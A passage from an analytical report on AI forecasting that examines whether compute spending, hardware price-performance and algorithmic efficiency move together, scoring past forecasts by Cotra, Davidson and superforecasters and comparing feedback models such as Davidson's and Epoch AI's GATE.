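Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which implied that researchers cannot replace experiments, has a similar problem. Their equation regresses research compute per employee on relative prices and training compute. Since they set research compute at a third of training compute, the same training figures appear on both sides, and the equation reduces to a regression of headcount on prices and training compute. The estimate therefore contains no information about how much compute the labs actually gave their researchers.

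An analyst can avoid these errors by taking each factor from a separate source, for example spending from company accounts and hardware prices from chip sales. If that isn't possible, the analyst can use the formula above to calculate how large a correlation the shared error could create.

### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

Developers of past models chose how much compute and data to use, and their choices may have depended on how good their algorithms were. Perfect measurements of compute would not solve this problem. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises this objection to the method of *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

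That method assigns the same algorithmic quality to every model published at the same time. But one lab may have better algorithms than another, and the dataset doesn't record the difference. Whitfill expects labs to use small experiments to learn how good their algorithms are before they decide how far to scale up. If labs with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes the whole improvement to the data, an error economists call omitted-variable bias.

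To work out the direction of the error, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law by assuming that only data limits performance. The true relationship is then

ln(loss) = constant − δ × ln D − τ × year − δ × q

where q is hidden algorithm quality and τ is the yearly fall in log loss due to general algorithmic progress. The rate of progress, expressed as growth in effective data, is τ/δ. The analyst doesn't observe q and so leaves it out.

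Whitfill proves that the estimated rate of progress is too low when hidden quality and dataset size are positively correlated, and too high when they are negatively correlated. This holds if datasets have grown over time, more data lowers the loss, algorithms have improved, and any negative correlation is not too extreme.

If the correlation is positive, the regression attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to data, so its estimate of δ is too high. Because datasets have also grown over time, the regression then attributes too much of the fall in loss to data, and its estimate of τ is too low. Both errors reduce the estimate of τ/δ. If the correlation is negative, both errors are reversed.

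To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and publication dates from the 2024 study. Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year, about half of what the study had found, and δ at 0.37, then added random hidden quality. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations at each of several correlations between hidden quality and the logarithm of dataset size.

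| Correlation between hidden quality and dataset size | Estimated progress, true rate 45% a year |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 16.5% |
| −0.5 | 93% |

Whitfill warns readers not to take the exact figures too seriously, because they depend heavily on how much hidden quality varies between models.

It is unclear whether a positive or negative correlation is more realistic. A lab with strong data engineers may also have good algorithms, but a lab whose algorithms already put it ahead may see no need to pay for a much larger dataset.

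Whitfill finds some suggestive evidence for a negative correlation. Experiments with a fixed algorithm put δ at about 0.37, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates 0.04. Dividing by a δ nine times too small makes progress look about nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study's own explanation is that about 80 percent of its models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which it is hard to tell a small exponent from a large one.

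Selection bias alone probably cannot explain the ninefold difference. In Whitfill's equations, an error in δ also causes an error in τ:

estimated τ = true τ + (true δ − estimated δ) × yearly growth in ln D

The 2024 study estimates τ for data at 0.036. If selection bias had reduced δ from 0.37 to 0.04, the true τ would be 0.036 minus 0.33 times the annual growth in ln D. This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12 percent a year, which they almost certainly did, and a negative τ would mean that algorithms were getting worse. It is more likely that something else causes most of the gap between the two exponents, so dividing the published rate by nine is not a sound correction.

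The objection still holds, and Whitfill thinks it applies to almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from past models. It also makes a test of independence circular. To estimate algorithmic progress correctly, an analyst must first know how algorithm quality correlates with the amount of data and compute developers use, which is close to what the test is meant to measure.

### Experiments that fix the algorithm or the compute

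Whitfill prefers to solve this with experiments in which researchers assign the algorithm or the compute themselves, so that hidden quality doesn't influence the size of a run.

Scale-dependent gains are the easiest link to test by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency estimates at multiple scales as the ideal new data for separating the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute. Suppose researchers compare an old and a new algorithm at five sizes, each ten times the last, and measure the gain at each size to within about 12 percent. The standard error of γ, which measures how fast the gain grows with compute, would be about 0.016. That is small enough to detect the value of 0.05 that Chen and colleagues' results imply, and easily small enough to detect the Transformer's 0.39. Ten training runs could therefore show whether the gain grows with compute for one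 pair of algorithms, which the historical record could not show this century.

The published experiments of this kind use small models, so the main missing evidence is from runs at the scale of current frontier models. If the efficiency gain kept growing at that scale, that would be evidence against independence. A constant gain would support independence only for the algorithms tested, since new ones might behave differently.

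Testing whether algorithmic discovery depends on compute is harder. A lab would have to give randomly chosen teams more compute, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, and no lab has published such a trial. If the teams with more compute found larger efficiency gains, that would be strong evidence against independence. The trial would understate the effect if teams shared their findings, because the other teams would benefit too.

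### Outside shocks

Economists cannot randomly assign an investment boom or a chip shortage, so they look for an instrument, which is an event or condition that changes one factor and affects the other only through that change. For example, a fire at a chip-packaging plant would delay deliveries to some labs without directly changing what their researchers know. If algorithmic progress then slowed at those labs compared with others, the factors would not be independent.

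Export controls might provide a test, although smuggling and cloud rental weaken their effect on the compute that developers can use. The study of wartime production is the closest precedent for testing the link between spending and price-performance, because military needs determined the orders. A comparable test for AI chips would need a change in orders unrelated to their price. If chips became cheaper after an unexpected increase in orders, that would be evidence against independence.

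In their study of AI labs, Whitfill and Wu worried that a general rise in research productivity could increase both wages and the use of compute. So they used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument to predict the part of each lab's costs that came from outside the lab. Their estimates of how easily researchers and compute replace each other changed little, from 2.58 to 2.77 in one version and from −0.10 to 0.13 in the other.

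This is only modest reassurance. In the second version, the instrument's F-statistic is 9.88, just below the common rule-of-thumb threshold of 10. Local wages also may not be an outside influence, since an AI boom can raise pay for skilled workers in cities like San Francisco.

### Comparisons between laboratories

If neither experiments nor shocks are available, researchers can compare labs in the same year. This removes trends that all labs share, so two factors no longer appear linked just because both rose over time.

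*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) has the largest dataset of this kind, with 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It estimates how each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, depends on its training compute, release period and developer. Developers that train larger models seem to be less efficient, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no relationship.

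The negative sign fits Whitfill's idea that labs with better algorithms have less need to scale up, but errors in the compute figures could also produce it. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameter count and dataset size, and for many large proprietary models they use an outside website's estimates of both. If those estimates are too high, the developers will look both larger and less efficient than they are. The main results held when the researchers left these models out, but that doesn't make the relationship between size and efficiency more precise.

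The same data weakly suggest that progress is faster at larger scale. Mertens and colleagues report separate regressions for the larger and smaller models of major developers, with 61 models in each group. Applying their formula to those results gives an efficiency gain between the first and last periods of about 51-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones. A difference this large, if real, would be strong evidence against independence. However, the gain for smaller models is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. The figure for larger models is calculated by dividing by the estimated effect of compute. Random errors in the compute data would make that estimate too small and so exaggerate the gain.

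A better dataset would track each lab's research compute and algorithmic efficiency over several years. If labs whose research compute grew faster than their rivals' later improved their algorithms faster, that would be evidence against independence. The closest existing dataset, Whitfill and Wu's 27 yearly observations, lacks direct figures for both quantities. Even with 27 accurate and independent observations, a measured correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.61.

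A panel could also miss a real link, because labs copy each other's methods. If one lab's experiments improve everyone's algorithms, its progress may look no faster than its rivals', even though total research compute determines the pace of the whole field. Comparing labs within the same year also removes the effects of recessions and investor confidence, which could account for much of the correlation that forecasters need to estimate.

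## What do missed forecasts show about correlated errors?

Several forecasters underestimated more than one factor at once, but few of their forecasts are old enough to check, and those few relied on much of the same evidence. The clearest case is a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters underestimated both spending and price-performance by a factor of about five, and so underestimated physical compute by a factor of nearly 30. Cotra's 2020 forecast was wrong mainly about algorithmic progress, while the errors in her spending and hardware forecasts for 2025 roughly cancelled out.

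### Linked factors and linked mistakes

A forecaster's errors can be correlated even if hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending are not. Suppose a forecaster believes that fast trends rarely last, and so predicts slightly slower change in all three. If that belief is wrong, all three forecasts will underestimate the change. An unexpected investment boom could produce the same pattern by speeding up the actual change in all three.

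Both kinds of correlation should widen a forecaster's stated range, because the range has to cover the difference between forecast and outcome, whatever causes it. If the forecasts for all three growth rates are 0.1 OOM a year too low, the forecast for total growth is 0.3 OOM a year too low. If one of the three errors were in the other direction, the total would be only 0.1 OOM a year too low. A forecaster who expects 0.7 OOM a year when actual growth is 1.0 will expect the gap in the earlier example to close in 8.6 years instead of 6.

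The distinction matters more after a missed forecast, because it affects who has reason to revise their forecasts of the other factors. Every forecaster does if a boom caused the miss, but only those who share a habit of caution do if that habit caused it.

### Scoring Cotra and Davidson

Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up research. In 2025 John Crox updated it with newer estimates from Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten drew on his comparison to score both forecasters. The table gives growth per year.

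| Factor | Cotra | Davidson, original settings | Later estimates used by Crox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.2× to 2025, then 1.3× to 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| Price-performance | 1.3× | very slow growth | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× | about 1.2× | 3× |
| Effective compute | about 3.8× to 2025, then 2.5× | about 2.5× | about 12× |

Cotra's growth rate of 2.2× a year follows from two of her spending forecasts, at least $20 million for one training run by the end of 2020 and $1 billion by 2025. Her slower rate applies mostly to future years, so it is too early to score.

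Astral Codex Ten judges Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on spending and price-performance but far off on algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve about 1.3× a year, compared with a later estimate of 3×. "Pretty close" seems fair for Cotra's growth rates up to 2025, but it is too generous to Davidson on hardware, since his original settings had price-performance growing very slowly.

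The two reviews also give different totals for annual growth. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra and Davidson's forecast of 3.6× with an actual 10.7×, while Crox compares about 2.5× with about 12×. The estimates of actual growth are close, since Astral Codex Ten multiplies 3.6× growth in physical compute by 3× for algorithms, and Crox multiplies 4× by 3×. (This 3.6× is separate from the forecast total of 3.6×.) The forecast totals differ more, probably because 3.6× describes the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to grow quickly, whereas 2.5× matches her later rates and Davidson's settings.

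The share of the error that algorithms account for depends on which totals are used. With Astral Codex Ten's totals, the forecasts were 0.47 OOM a year too low, and algorithms account for 77 percent of the error. With Crox's totals, the error is 0.68 OOM a year, and algorithms account for about 56 percent of it.

In both versions, the errors in physical compute and algorithms are in the same direction. With the first pair of totals, the miss would have been 0.25 OOM instead of 0.47 if the error in physical compute had been the same size but in the opposite direction. A forecaster who expected 3.6× growth and used the standard deviations from the earlier example would have given growth of 10.7× or more a probability of about 2 percent with independent rates and 8 percent with perfect correlation.

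Faster growth explains only part of the change in the projected date. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox changed more than the growth rates. The new rates alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. With both changes, his central case gives late 2028. He acknowledges that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to support with data.

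### Where the algorithmic error came from

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which implies algorithmic progress of about 1.7× a year, and then assumed a slower rate. If the actual rate was 3× a year, about two thirds of her error came from the study's estimate and the rest from her adjustment.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in image classification, while frontier AI still had plenty of room for improvement. But Hadshar cites a December 2022 estimate by Epoch AI that the compute needed for image classification had halved every 0.75 years, an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year. Cotra's source may therefore have underestimated progress even in image classification.

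The algorithmic error may also share a cause with the spending error. In Davidson's model, algorithms improve as developers put more people and compute into research. Crox had to raise the growth of those inputs from 18 to 140 percent a year to reproduce algorithmic progress of 3× a year. If this is right, Davidson underestimated the growth of research that the same investors were funding. But Crox chose 140 percent to match the 3× rather than measuring it, so the calculation illustrates a possible link but is not evidence for one.

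Algorithmic gains that grow with scale could link the errors more directly, since a forecaster who expects smaller training runs will also expect smaller gains. But if all gains grew with scale as the Transformer's did, the 0.11 OOM error in physical compute would explain only 0.04 OOM of the 0.36 OOM error in algorithms.

### Two errors that cancelled

Comparing levels in a single year gives a different result from comparing growth rates. In 2020, Cotra expected that a developer would spend $1 billion in 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

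Her price-performance figure was much too low. In 2022 she raised it to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, and Hadshar lists her reasons:

- Nvidia's newer A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used.
- Large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed.
- Developers were using about half of their chips' peak speed, up from a third.

These corrections multiply to a factor of 6 to 14. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance had already passed even the revised figure.

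Cotra's spending figure was probably too high. *Most expensive AI training run by year*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at $178 million. At 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, that buys about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.7 times as much as Cotra expected. By these figures, her spending estimate was more than five times too high and her price-performance estimate nearly ten times too low, so the two errors mostly cancelled when multiplied.

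This is only a rough check, because the two spending figures may cover different years and count costs differently. Cotra also meant to include unreleased models, which outsiders can't easily price. Still, the errors could plausibly cancel, because Cotra estimated spending partly by converting the FLOP of existing and expected training runs into dollars. Overestimating hardware prices would therefore have raised her spending estimate too.

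### The tournament's compute forecasts

The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made errors that added up. Hadshar converted their answers into inputs for Cotra's model:

| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | "Most aggressive" | "Most conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 2024 (Cotra: 2025) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸, revised | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
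| Largest training run, 2024 (Cotra: 2025) | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of price-performance, years | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Doubling time of spending, years | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Halving time of compute needed, years | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Median date | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

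The superforecasters' medians for 2024 imply a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and their most aggressive values imply about 10²⁶. The rough figure of 7 × 10²⁶ is 28 times the median-based one.

Part of the hardware error arises because the question asked for retail prices, while large buyers may pay a third to a half as much. The question's wording does not explain the spending error, but the superforecasters lacked important information about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already spent about $50 million on training the model by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed.

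Pessimism about the economy may also have affected several of the superforecasters' answers. Technology shares had fallen sharply in 2022, which fits their worries about cost-cutting and economic decline. Cotra cited the same downturn that year when she lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion training run.

The forecast's "most aggressive" and "most conservative" cases in effect assume that errors are perfectly correlated. They give combined growth rates of 0.36 and 0.16 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with a median of 0.30. If the errors were independent, the same inputs would give a 90 percent interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.34, so perfect correlation makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide. But Epoch AI's later estimates imply growth of about 1.03 OOM a year, nearly three times the upper limit of the wider interval. The ranges for the separate factors were too low and too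 narrow for correlation alone to make up the difference.

The superforecasters could still be more accurate than this suggests. Their forecast growth rates for spending and hardware cover 2024 to 2050, so a long slump after the present boom would bring the actual average down.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach:

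| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth a year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Algorithmic progress, OOM a year | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

The default median here is later than the 2029 quoted earlier because Epoch AI had not yet raised its default for spending growth. Replacing the defaults with the superforecasters' inputs delays the median by 29 years. Spending growth has the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' 90 percent intervals for both lie entirely below Epoch AI's 80 percent intervals.

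When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI by 2070 a probability of 3.75 percent. The Direct Approach gave 53 percent when run with their own inputs. General scepticism about AI could explain both the low inputs and the low direct answer. But the direct question required world output to grow more than 15 percent in a year, and someone could doubt growth that fast without expecting slow progress in compute.

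### Did the same people misjudge AI in general?

The tournament's benchmark questions support the idea of a shared error about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts had given to the results AI systems achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
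| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3 percent, the probability the superforecasters gave to the least likely one. Treating the results as independent would be a serious mistake, because all four depend on better AI models. However, a surprise in the world and a shared bias would produce the same misses, so the results can't be used to tell them apart.

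Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected direct air capture to remove about 32 times as much carbon dioxide as it did. Whatever made participants too cautious about AI was therefore probably specific to AI, rather than a general pessimism about technology.

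*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Both groups faced the same events, so some of the superforecasters' remaining error probably came from how they formed their judgements.

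Other forecasts were accurate or too high. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated compute. The compute result is only weak evidence against a pattern of underestimation, because the questions included the speed of the world's top supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations instead of training AI. More recently, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. A forecaster who raises every growth rate today to correct for the errors of 2020 and 2022 could easily predict too much growth.

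### How much can a few misses show?

If three errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, all three would be in the same direction a quarter of the time. One forecast that underestimated all three growth rates is therefore almost no evidence of correlation. Three unrelated forecasts that each underestimated all three would be much stronger evidence, because independent errors would produce that result 1 time in 512.

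The forecasts by Cotra, Davidson and the tournament are related. Davidson built on Cotra's work, and the tournament measured algorithmic efficiency with the same image-classification test that Hernandez and Brown used. Hernandez and Brown's trend is based on six models. If that small dataset understated progress, it could have biased all three forecasts, so counting them as three independent observations would overstate the evidence.

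The tournament's individual answers could show more than its medians do. About 31 superforecasters answered each of the three compute questions. If those who expected fast spending growth also expected fast algorithmic progress, that would be direct evidence of correlated beliefs. But with 31 people, a measured correlation of 0.3 would have a 95 percent interval of about −0.06 to 0.59. Teammates also discussed their answers, which makes the sample even less informative. Comparing forecasters would also miss any mistake they all made.

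The size of the largest error is uncertain too, because researchers dispute how fast algorithms have improved. Cotra's forecast of 1.3× a year is 0.36 OOM below the usual estimate of 3×. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction from an early Transformer gives about 1.5×, which would reduce the error to 0.06 OOM, smaller than the error in physical compute, and make algorithmic progress one of Cotra's better forecasts. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6× would raise the error to 0.66 OOM. These estimates measure somewhat different things, and selection bias may affect those based on past models.

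## How do forecasts change when the links are built into the model?

Models that include the links project earlier dates, because AI in these models helps improve chips and algorithms and pay for both. In the best-known example, the date moves forward by about six years. Most of the speed-up comes near the end, so the forecast for the early years looks much like an extrapolation. The results depend on how strongly research responds to money and effort, which nobody has measured well. Forecasters still have to choose correlations, since they can overestimate the strength of several links at once, or underestimate it.

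An endogenous model calculates how fast spending grows and how fast hardware and algorithms improve, three rates that an extrapolation takes as inputs. In the model's equations, investment pays for research, research improves hardware and algorithms, and AI does a growing share of the work. If a user halves investment, hardware and algorithmic progress also slow, whereas in Cotra's spreadsheet they would continue unchanged.

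*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces two such models, Tom Davidson's from 2023 and Epoch AI's GATE from 2025, back to Cotra's report. Both use Cotra's method to set the compute requirement and then add the effect of automating research. If that method sets the requirement too high or too low, both models have the same error.

### What drives each factor in Davidson's model

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He multiplies the usual three factors but models a separate cause for each.

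Spending on the largest training run is the world's spending on computation times the share that goes to that run. Davidson assumes the share and world spending both grow faster once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value, which happens when AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks (3 percent according to a footnote). The share then triples every year until it reaches a cap, while world spending doubles about every three years. Without help from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.4 after the share stops rising.

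Price-performance depends on all the money spent on hardware research so far. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of this total doubles price-performance about five times. Faster growth in spending takes effect slowly because past spending makes up most of the total. If growth in yearly research spending jumps from 5 to 17 percent, the total's growth rate takes about eight years to reach 10 percent. Algorithmic efficiency follows the same kind of equation but responds less, doubling about 1.25 times for each doubling of total research spending.

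In Davidson's model, hardware research spending affects price-performance far more strongly than manufacturing experience does under the wartime learning rates. Under those rates, an extra 0.10 OOM a year of growth in chip spending adds at most 0.028 OOM a year to price-performance. In Davidson's model, the same extra growth in hardware research spending would eventually add 0.5 OOM a year. Both estimates can be right, since research budgets may grow more slowly than chip sales, but the choice between them greatly affects a forecast.

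AI affects all three factors as it takes over more tasks. If it does half of all research tasks, human researchers can put twice the effort into the other half, so research goes at least twice as fast. The speed-up can be larger if AI does far more work on its tasks than people did. Davidson puts it between 1/(1 − f) and 1/(1 − f)³ when a share f of tasks is automated, or between 2× and 8× when f is one half. A shortage of compute for experiments can still hold back software research. AI also raises world output, which increases spending on training runs.

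The weakest part of Davidson's model is the link from AI's performance to investment. He does not model what investors or developers stand to gain, and he calls his assumptions about spending before and after the wake-up "hacky".

### The same model with and without feedback

The fairest comparison is to run the same model with and without AI's contribution. Davidson estimates that getting from 20 percent to full automation takes 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. In the full model, this takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 years with AI's contribution. Average growth rises from 0.33 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

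A simplified version shows where this factor of about 2.5 comes from. Let x be the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do. Without feedback, x falls at a constant speed of 1, so going from 0.8 to 0 takes 0.8 units of time. With feedback, the speed is 1/x. Each small step then takes x times as long as before, and adding up the steps gives

0.8² / 2 = 0.32

Dividing 0.8 by 0.32 gives 2.5. The two versions start at the same speed when x is 1, and the last steps account for most of the time saved.

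Davidson's simulations show the same late acceleration. The table gives the median doubling time of each quantity in years. The last column adds the growth rates implied by the first two doubling times. This sum is approximate because the medians come from different runs.

| Years before full automation | Price-performance | Algorithmic efficiency | World output | Hardware and algorithms combined, OOM a year |
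|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Combined growth hardly changes between ten and five years before full automation, and then rises tenfold in four years. An analyst with data up to the five-year mark would see two fairly steady trends and might conclude that they were independent. Davidson acknowledges that the world output figures are probably too high because the model ignores delays in putting AI to use. Delays inside AI companies would also reduce the acceleration in research, although he expects those delays to be short.

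Feedback matters mostly near the end, so it shifts the arrival date less than one might expect from a 2.5-fold speed-up. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference from Cotra's dates to AI's contribution, and about two years to faster growth in the share of world output spent on one training run. Other changes push his dates later.

| Compute for full automation, 2020 algorithms | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
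|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson gives the shift in the last row as 8 years, although the dates are 12 years apart. The rows slightly understate the change, because he forecasts full automation, which he assumes takes ten times as much compute as Cotra's transformative AI. The assumed compute requirement affects the forecast more than the feedback does. When he replaces Cotra's distribution with one whose median is about five orders of magnitude lower, the median date moves from 2043 to 2034.

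### How strong the feedback is now

Davidson wrote before AI did much research, so he had to guess how strong the feedback would be. A September 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback is real but probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration, unless software is improving much faster than they assume.

The calculation relies on the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported. If all AI research had sped up that much, Davidson's formula would imply that AI was doing between 37 and 75 percent of the work. In his model, that is well into the last phase before AI does all of it. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineers who write code faster may still have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

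### Davidson correlated his inputs

Davidson's simulation correlates its input parameters, unlike the Direct Approach. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Half the draws for each parameter lay between his conservative value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and his aggressive value. The exception was the compute requirement, which he drew from Cotra's distribution. He lists three correlations as the most important:

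- Growth in different kinds of AI investment is strongly correlated, so fast growth in software research spending tends to come with fast growth in hardware research spending.
- A higher compute requirement tends to come with a larger gap between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them.
- A lower requirement tends to come with faster investment growth, because investment starts from a lower base.

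According to the instructions for the code, published as Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, a spreadsheet tab contains the rank correlations between groups of parameters. Anyone can change these values and rerun the simulation. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the draws for one parameter matches the order for another, so it works for distributions of any shape.

Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which would make extreme dates too likely. But his draws never fall outside the conservative and aggressive values, which makes extreme dates less likely. In the code's instructions, those values are instead the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a tenth of the draws would fall outside them. If the published results came from that version, the draws had no such limit to offset the effect of overly strong correlations.

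He added another dependence by discarding some draws. If a set of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research, he kept the compute requirement and drew the other inputs again. This prevents a low requirement from being paired with a very large gap, and lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

The third correlation on his list has the opposite effect to one of Cotra's assumptions. Cotra expected slower algorithmic progress if the requirement was low, which makes very early and very late dates less likely. Davidson expected investment to grow faster in that case, which makes those dates more likely. In the earlier example with an uncertain gap, a correlation of −0.5 between the gap and growth would raise the date's relative spread from 0.55 to 0.65, nearly as much as a correlation of 0.5 lowers it. Both expectations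 are reasonable, and their effects could largely cancel out.

### GATE's equations

*GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, models the world economy. Each year an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. In the basic version, the planner knows the future and chooses the split that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Spending therefore depends on how much automation will eventually be worth.

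Price-performance H and algorithmic efficiency A follow two equations of the same form:

(dH/dt) / H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × R_H^λ_H

(dA/dt) / A = θ_A × A^(−φ_A) × R_A^λ_A

R is yearly research spending in dollars. The exponent λ sets how much extra money speeds up progress, φ sets how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves, and θ sets the overall speed. Both equations are versions of the idea-production equation, with money in place of experimental compute. Both growth rates shrink as the technology nears a physical or mathematical limit. When the technology is halfway to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude, growth is half what it would otherwise be.

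With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending initially raises the rate of progress by only 10 percent. Over longer periods, the growth rate settles at λ/φ times that of research spending, or about 1.8 times for hardware and 0.44 times for algorithms. *GATE* starts with algorithmic efficiency doubling every year. To sustain that pace, spending on software research would have to grow about fivefold a year. If spending stayed constant, progress would fall to less than half its original rate by the time algorithms were ten times as efficient, even if efficiency had no upper limit. An extrapolation of the current trend would not include this slowdown.

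The two factors affect the world's stock of effective compute C in different ways:

dC/dt = C × (dA/dt)/A − δ × C + I × H × A

Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, so the first term applies to the whole stock. The second term is the loss of old chips, which *GATE* puts at 30 percent a year. The third term is the addition of new chips, which are the only ones that benefit from better hardware. In that term, I is the money that ends up as chips.

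When the world buys just enough chips to replace the ones that wear out, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles effective compute at once. If new chips instead become twice as good for their price, effective compute is only 26 percent higher after a year and 78 percent higher after five. When spending on chips grows 60 percent a year, new chips make up more of the stock, and the same hardware improvement puts effective compute 54 percent above its previous path after a year. Hardware progress therefore takes longer to reach developers when spending slows. A forecast that multiplies current spending by the price-performance of the newest chip leaves out this link between spending growth and the speed at which hardware progress takes effect.

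### Rising costs and missing links in GATE

*GATE* also makes chips more expensive when the world buys them quickly. If purchases in a year add a share x to the existing stock, the cost per unit rises by a factor of

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

The default a is 2 years, based on the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the default χ is 4. Raising purchases from 30 to 60 percent of the stock roughly doubles the unit cost, so buying twice as many chips takes four times the spending. That increase looks too steep, because Epoch AI's estimates show no rise in the price of Nvidia's H100 while demand for it rose sharply. The cost term also covers factories and data centres, but Epoch AI chose the value of χ because chip supply is hard to expand, and did not estimate it from data.

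*GATE* leaves out some links. It uses one measure of algorithmic efficiency for training runs of every size, so it cannot include gains that grow with scale, and it omits competition between developers. It divides ordinary labour into tasks but measures research only in dollars, so the dispute over whether researchers can replace experimental compute does not apply to it. In GATE, AI speeds up research by making the economy richer and investment more worthwhile. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes both GATE and Davidson's model as dividing hardware and software research into tasks that AI gradually takes over, which fits Davidson's model better.

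### GATE's spending results

Epoch AI's GATE model produces extreme forecasts. Its announcement, *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in compute could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, the world gets enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3 percent a year. According to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, world output grows 23 percent in 2027 in the default run. By contrast, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists growth effects of less than 1 percent from economists at the OECD and the European Central Bank.

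These figures describe what a planner should do, which is very different from what companies will do. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to the Stargate project. The default run immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Epoch AI also states in its documentation that the outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

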